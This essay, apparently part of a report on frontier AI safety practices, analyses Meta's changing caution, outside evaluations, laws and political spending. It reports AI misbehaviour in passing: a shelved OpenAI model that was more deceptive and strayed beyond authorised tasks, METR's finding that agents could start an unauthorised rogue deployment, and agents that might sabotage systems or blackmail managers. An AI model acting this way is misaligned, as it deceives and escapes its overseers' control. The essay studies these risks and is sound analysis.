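Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by only weeks. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers would not have wanted a deceptive assistant. Still, OpenAI gave up a finished product during a close race and cited safety as the reason.

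Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This gave the owners of important software time to repair it before similar abilities spread. Not all such restraint was voluntary. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

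Meta has no equally clear example from these years. The nearest is the Llama 2 model it delayed in 2023. In September 2026, Wang said that Meta had not yet had to pause any work, and he credited safety spending. He may have been right, but Meta's models had also been less capable than those OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, so it had faced fewer decisions of this kind.

The gap is narrower on access for outside assessors. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR soon reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. OpenAI announced in November that it would admit assessors from METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope.

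Meta had already taken part in a METR pilot project. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

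Meta deserves credit for taking part, because the companies had no right to approve the published report. But each could withdraw at any point without the public finding out, and could remove private information about itself. METR also says it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. So the report shows that Meta was willing to be examined, but it doesn't show whether Meta's monitoring was better or worse than the other companies'.

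Meta seems to have done better than OpenAI on the timing of outside testing. According to the index, outside testers finished with Muse Spark before Meta used it widely inside the company, but finished with GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use at OpenAI. Testing first is the right order if a model might sabotage its developer's own computers. However, one of Meta's testers was Scale AI, in which Meta owns a large stake.

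### What explains the changes at Meta

Companies differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare. Comparing Meta with its own past removes some of those differences, since Zuckerberg was in charge throughout. Meta ran two uplift studies for Llama 3.1 in 2024, published about a page on catastrophic risk for Llama 4 in 2025, and published more than 50 pages for Muse Spark in 2026. Zuckerberg's public view became somewhat more cautious in July 2025, which fits the increase in safety work from Llama 4 to Muse Spark but not the earlier decrease from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4.

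The abilities of the three models fit Meta's behavior better than its leaders' views do. Llama 3.1 was close to the best models of its day, so Meta had reason to look for dangerous abilities. Llama 4 trailed the best models, and Meta may have thought it obviously safe. Muse Spark also trailed, but Meta could no longer rule out that it would help someone build a weapon. On this view, Meta became more careful because its models became more dangerous. That is a sensible approach, but it would offer little protection if Meta misjudged a model and did the safety work too late.

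New laws explain part of the increase in 2026. SB 53 took effect in January, and the EU gained the power to enforce its own rules in August. According to the index, several companies published fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached. But laws seem to do more to make companies write documents than to make them careful, since SpaceXAI faces the same laws as Meta and fell in the ranking while Meta rose.

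Staff changes are another plausible cause. According to the index, Meta's greater emphasis on catastrophic risk dates from its 2025 reorganisation, when Wang took over its AI work. Shortly before he joined, Wang had written with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt that superintelligence could let rogue actors engineer biological weapons. LeCun, the company's most prominent scientist until then, thought such fears were foolish. So a leader's belief may have mattered, but it was the belief of the person who ran the models rather than that of the chief executive. Zuckerberg chose Wang, though apparently to catch up with competitors.

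Pressure from employees and the public probably has some effect too. SpaceXAI restricted Grok's image tools only after a scandal, and Meta confirmed its breach on the day a newspaper reported it. But Meta makes it harder for employees to apply pressure. The index's graders thought its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

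None of these explanations accounts well for the release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The laws were the same as in the spring, Wang was still in charge, and the model was probably about as dangerous as related closed models. But Meta now had a better model to sell and wanted to lead the West in open models. Commercial position therefore best explains whether Meta publishes its weights, while ability, law and staff better explain how much it tests and reports.

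Companies can also have commercial reasons to be careful. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, and a bank is unlikely to buy an agent that might blackmail its managers. It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's care comes from its founders' fears and how much from its customers' wishes, and it will stay hard until a dangerous model would also be profitable.

### The doubter who trails and the believer who leads

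Meta's defenders could argue that a sceptical company with second-rate models threatens nobody, and that the real danger comes from companies that fear catastrophe but build the most powerful systems. This argument has considerable merit. The leading company meets each new danger first and can't learn from anyone else's experience. If AI systems start improving themselves beyond human control, this will probably happen first at a company with the best models. The leading company's progress also pushes its competitors to move faster.

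The case against the doubter is that trailing offers protection only for a while. Suppose the leader has a small chance *r* of causing a catastrophe in each month after it builds a dangerous model. A follower reaches the same point *L* months later and is *k* times as careless, so its monthly risk is *kr*. After *t* months, the leader has added a total risk of about *rt* and the follower about *kr*(*t* − *L*). The follower has added as much as the leader when

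t = kL/(k − 1)

If the follower is six months behind and five times as careless, its total risk equals the first company's after seven and a half months, only six weeks after the follower gets the dangerous model. If it is twice as careless, this takes a year. These figures are invented, but they show that a lag of several months does little to offset a large difference in care.

The sum assumes that danger begins at a fixed level of ability. This is reasonable for misuse. A model that can guide someone through making a virus remains dangerous after a better model comes out, and a follower that publishes its weights can give that ability to everyone. But by then defenders may have used the leader's model to prepare, which would lower the risk from the follower's model. They can do this more easily in software than in biology.

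The assumption is less plausible for loss of control. The danger may keep growing as systems become more capable, so the leading company would always have the most dangerous system, and its worry would not protect it if nobody knew how to control that system. A company like Meta is therefore probably the greater danger on biological weapons, because it publishes its weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the greater danger on loss of control. This division may not last, because Meta's Wonder came within two points of a leading Anthropic model in October 2026. If Meta stays that close, it will both doubt the danger and build models near the frontier.

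### Meta's spending on elections

A large company can also affect catastrophic risk through politics, where its leaders' opinions affect far more than its own models. Meta set up a political committee in California in August 2025, and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, the following month. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million (about three hours of its revenue) on that year's state elections, starting in Texas and Illinois, to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

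State elections are a shrewd choice for political spending because campaigns are much cheaper than at the federal level and the strictest American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states. Congress has passed no general law on the subject. Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047 in 2024, and groups it belongs to opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. The Illinois legislature still passed SB 315, which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. This would make up for one of the main weaknesses of Meta's framework.

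Meta says it wants one national standard instead of conflicting state laws. That position is reasonable, and it concerns how to regulate AI rather than how large the risk is. But if Congress does nothing, arguing for national rules instead of state laws is in effect arguing for no rules.

Companies whose leaders say they are concerned do not all support stricter laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. It also endorsed SB 53 and SB 315. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 315. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped found Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome rules, including safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such committees itself.

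This spending could matter more than how carefully Meta handles its own models. In the earlier example of five developers that each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk was about 4.9%. If Meta alone halved its risk, the total would fall to 4.4%, but a law that made all five halve theirs would reduce it to 2.5%. Defeating an effective law would do more harm than Meta could undo by being careful. If the law would not have worked, defeating it would do no harm, and nobody yet has much evidence of how well these laws work.

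### How little so few companies can prove

Seven of the nine companies in the index have leaders with a fairly clear public view of the risk. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Z.ai have expressed serious concern, and their companies average 1.70 points. Zuckerberg and Mensch have played the danger down, and their companies average 0.83. The difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 21 ways to pick two companies out of seven, four give a gap at least this large, so one would turn up about 19% of the time even if leaders' views had nothing to do with the scores.

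Even that overstates the evidence, because the result depends on how one classifies Zuckerberg. He accepts that AI might endanger humanity, and mainly disagrees about the remedy. Without him, Mistral is the only company left on the sceptical side, and one of the six companies had to come last whatever its leaders believed.

There are too few companies to test reliably whether leaders' views predict how carefully a company behaves. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 29 companies to detect a fairly strong correlation (0.5) four times out of five. The existing companies are also not independent of one another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the same contractors test several companies' models, and many of the companies' safety frameworks follow the same commitments made in Seoul.

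A change of leader at a company whose models, customers and legal duties stayed the same would be more informative. Meta came closest to this in 2025, when Wang took over and LeCun lost influence. But within a few months Meta also changed its products, research staff and attitude to open weights, and California passed a new law. So nobody can say how much of the change in Meta's conduct was due to Wang's beliefs.
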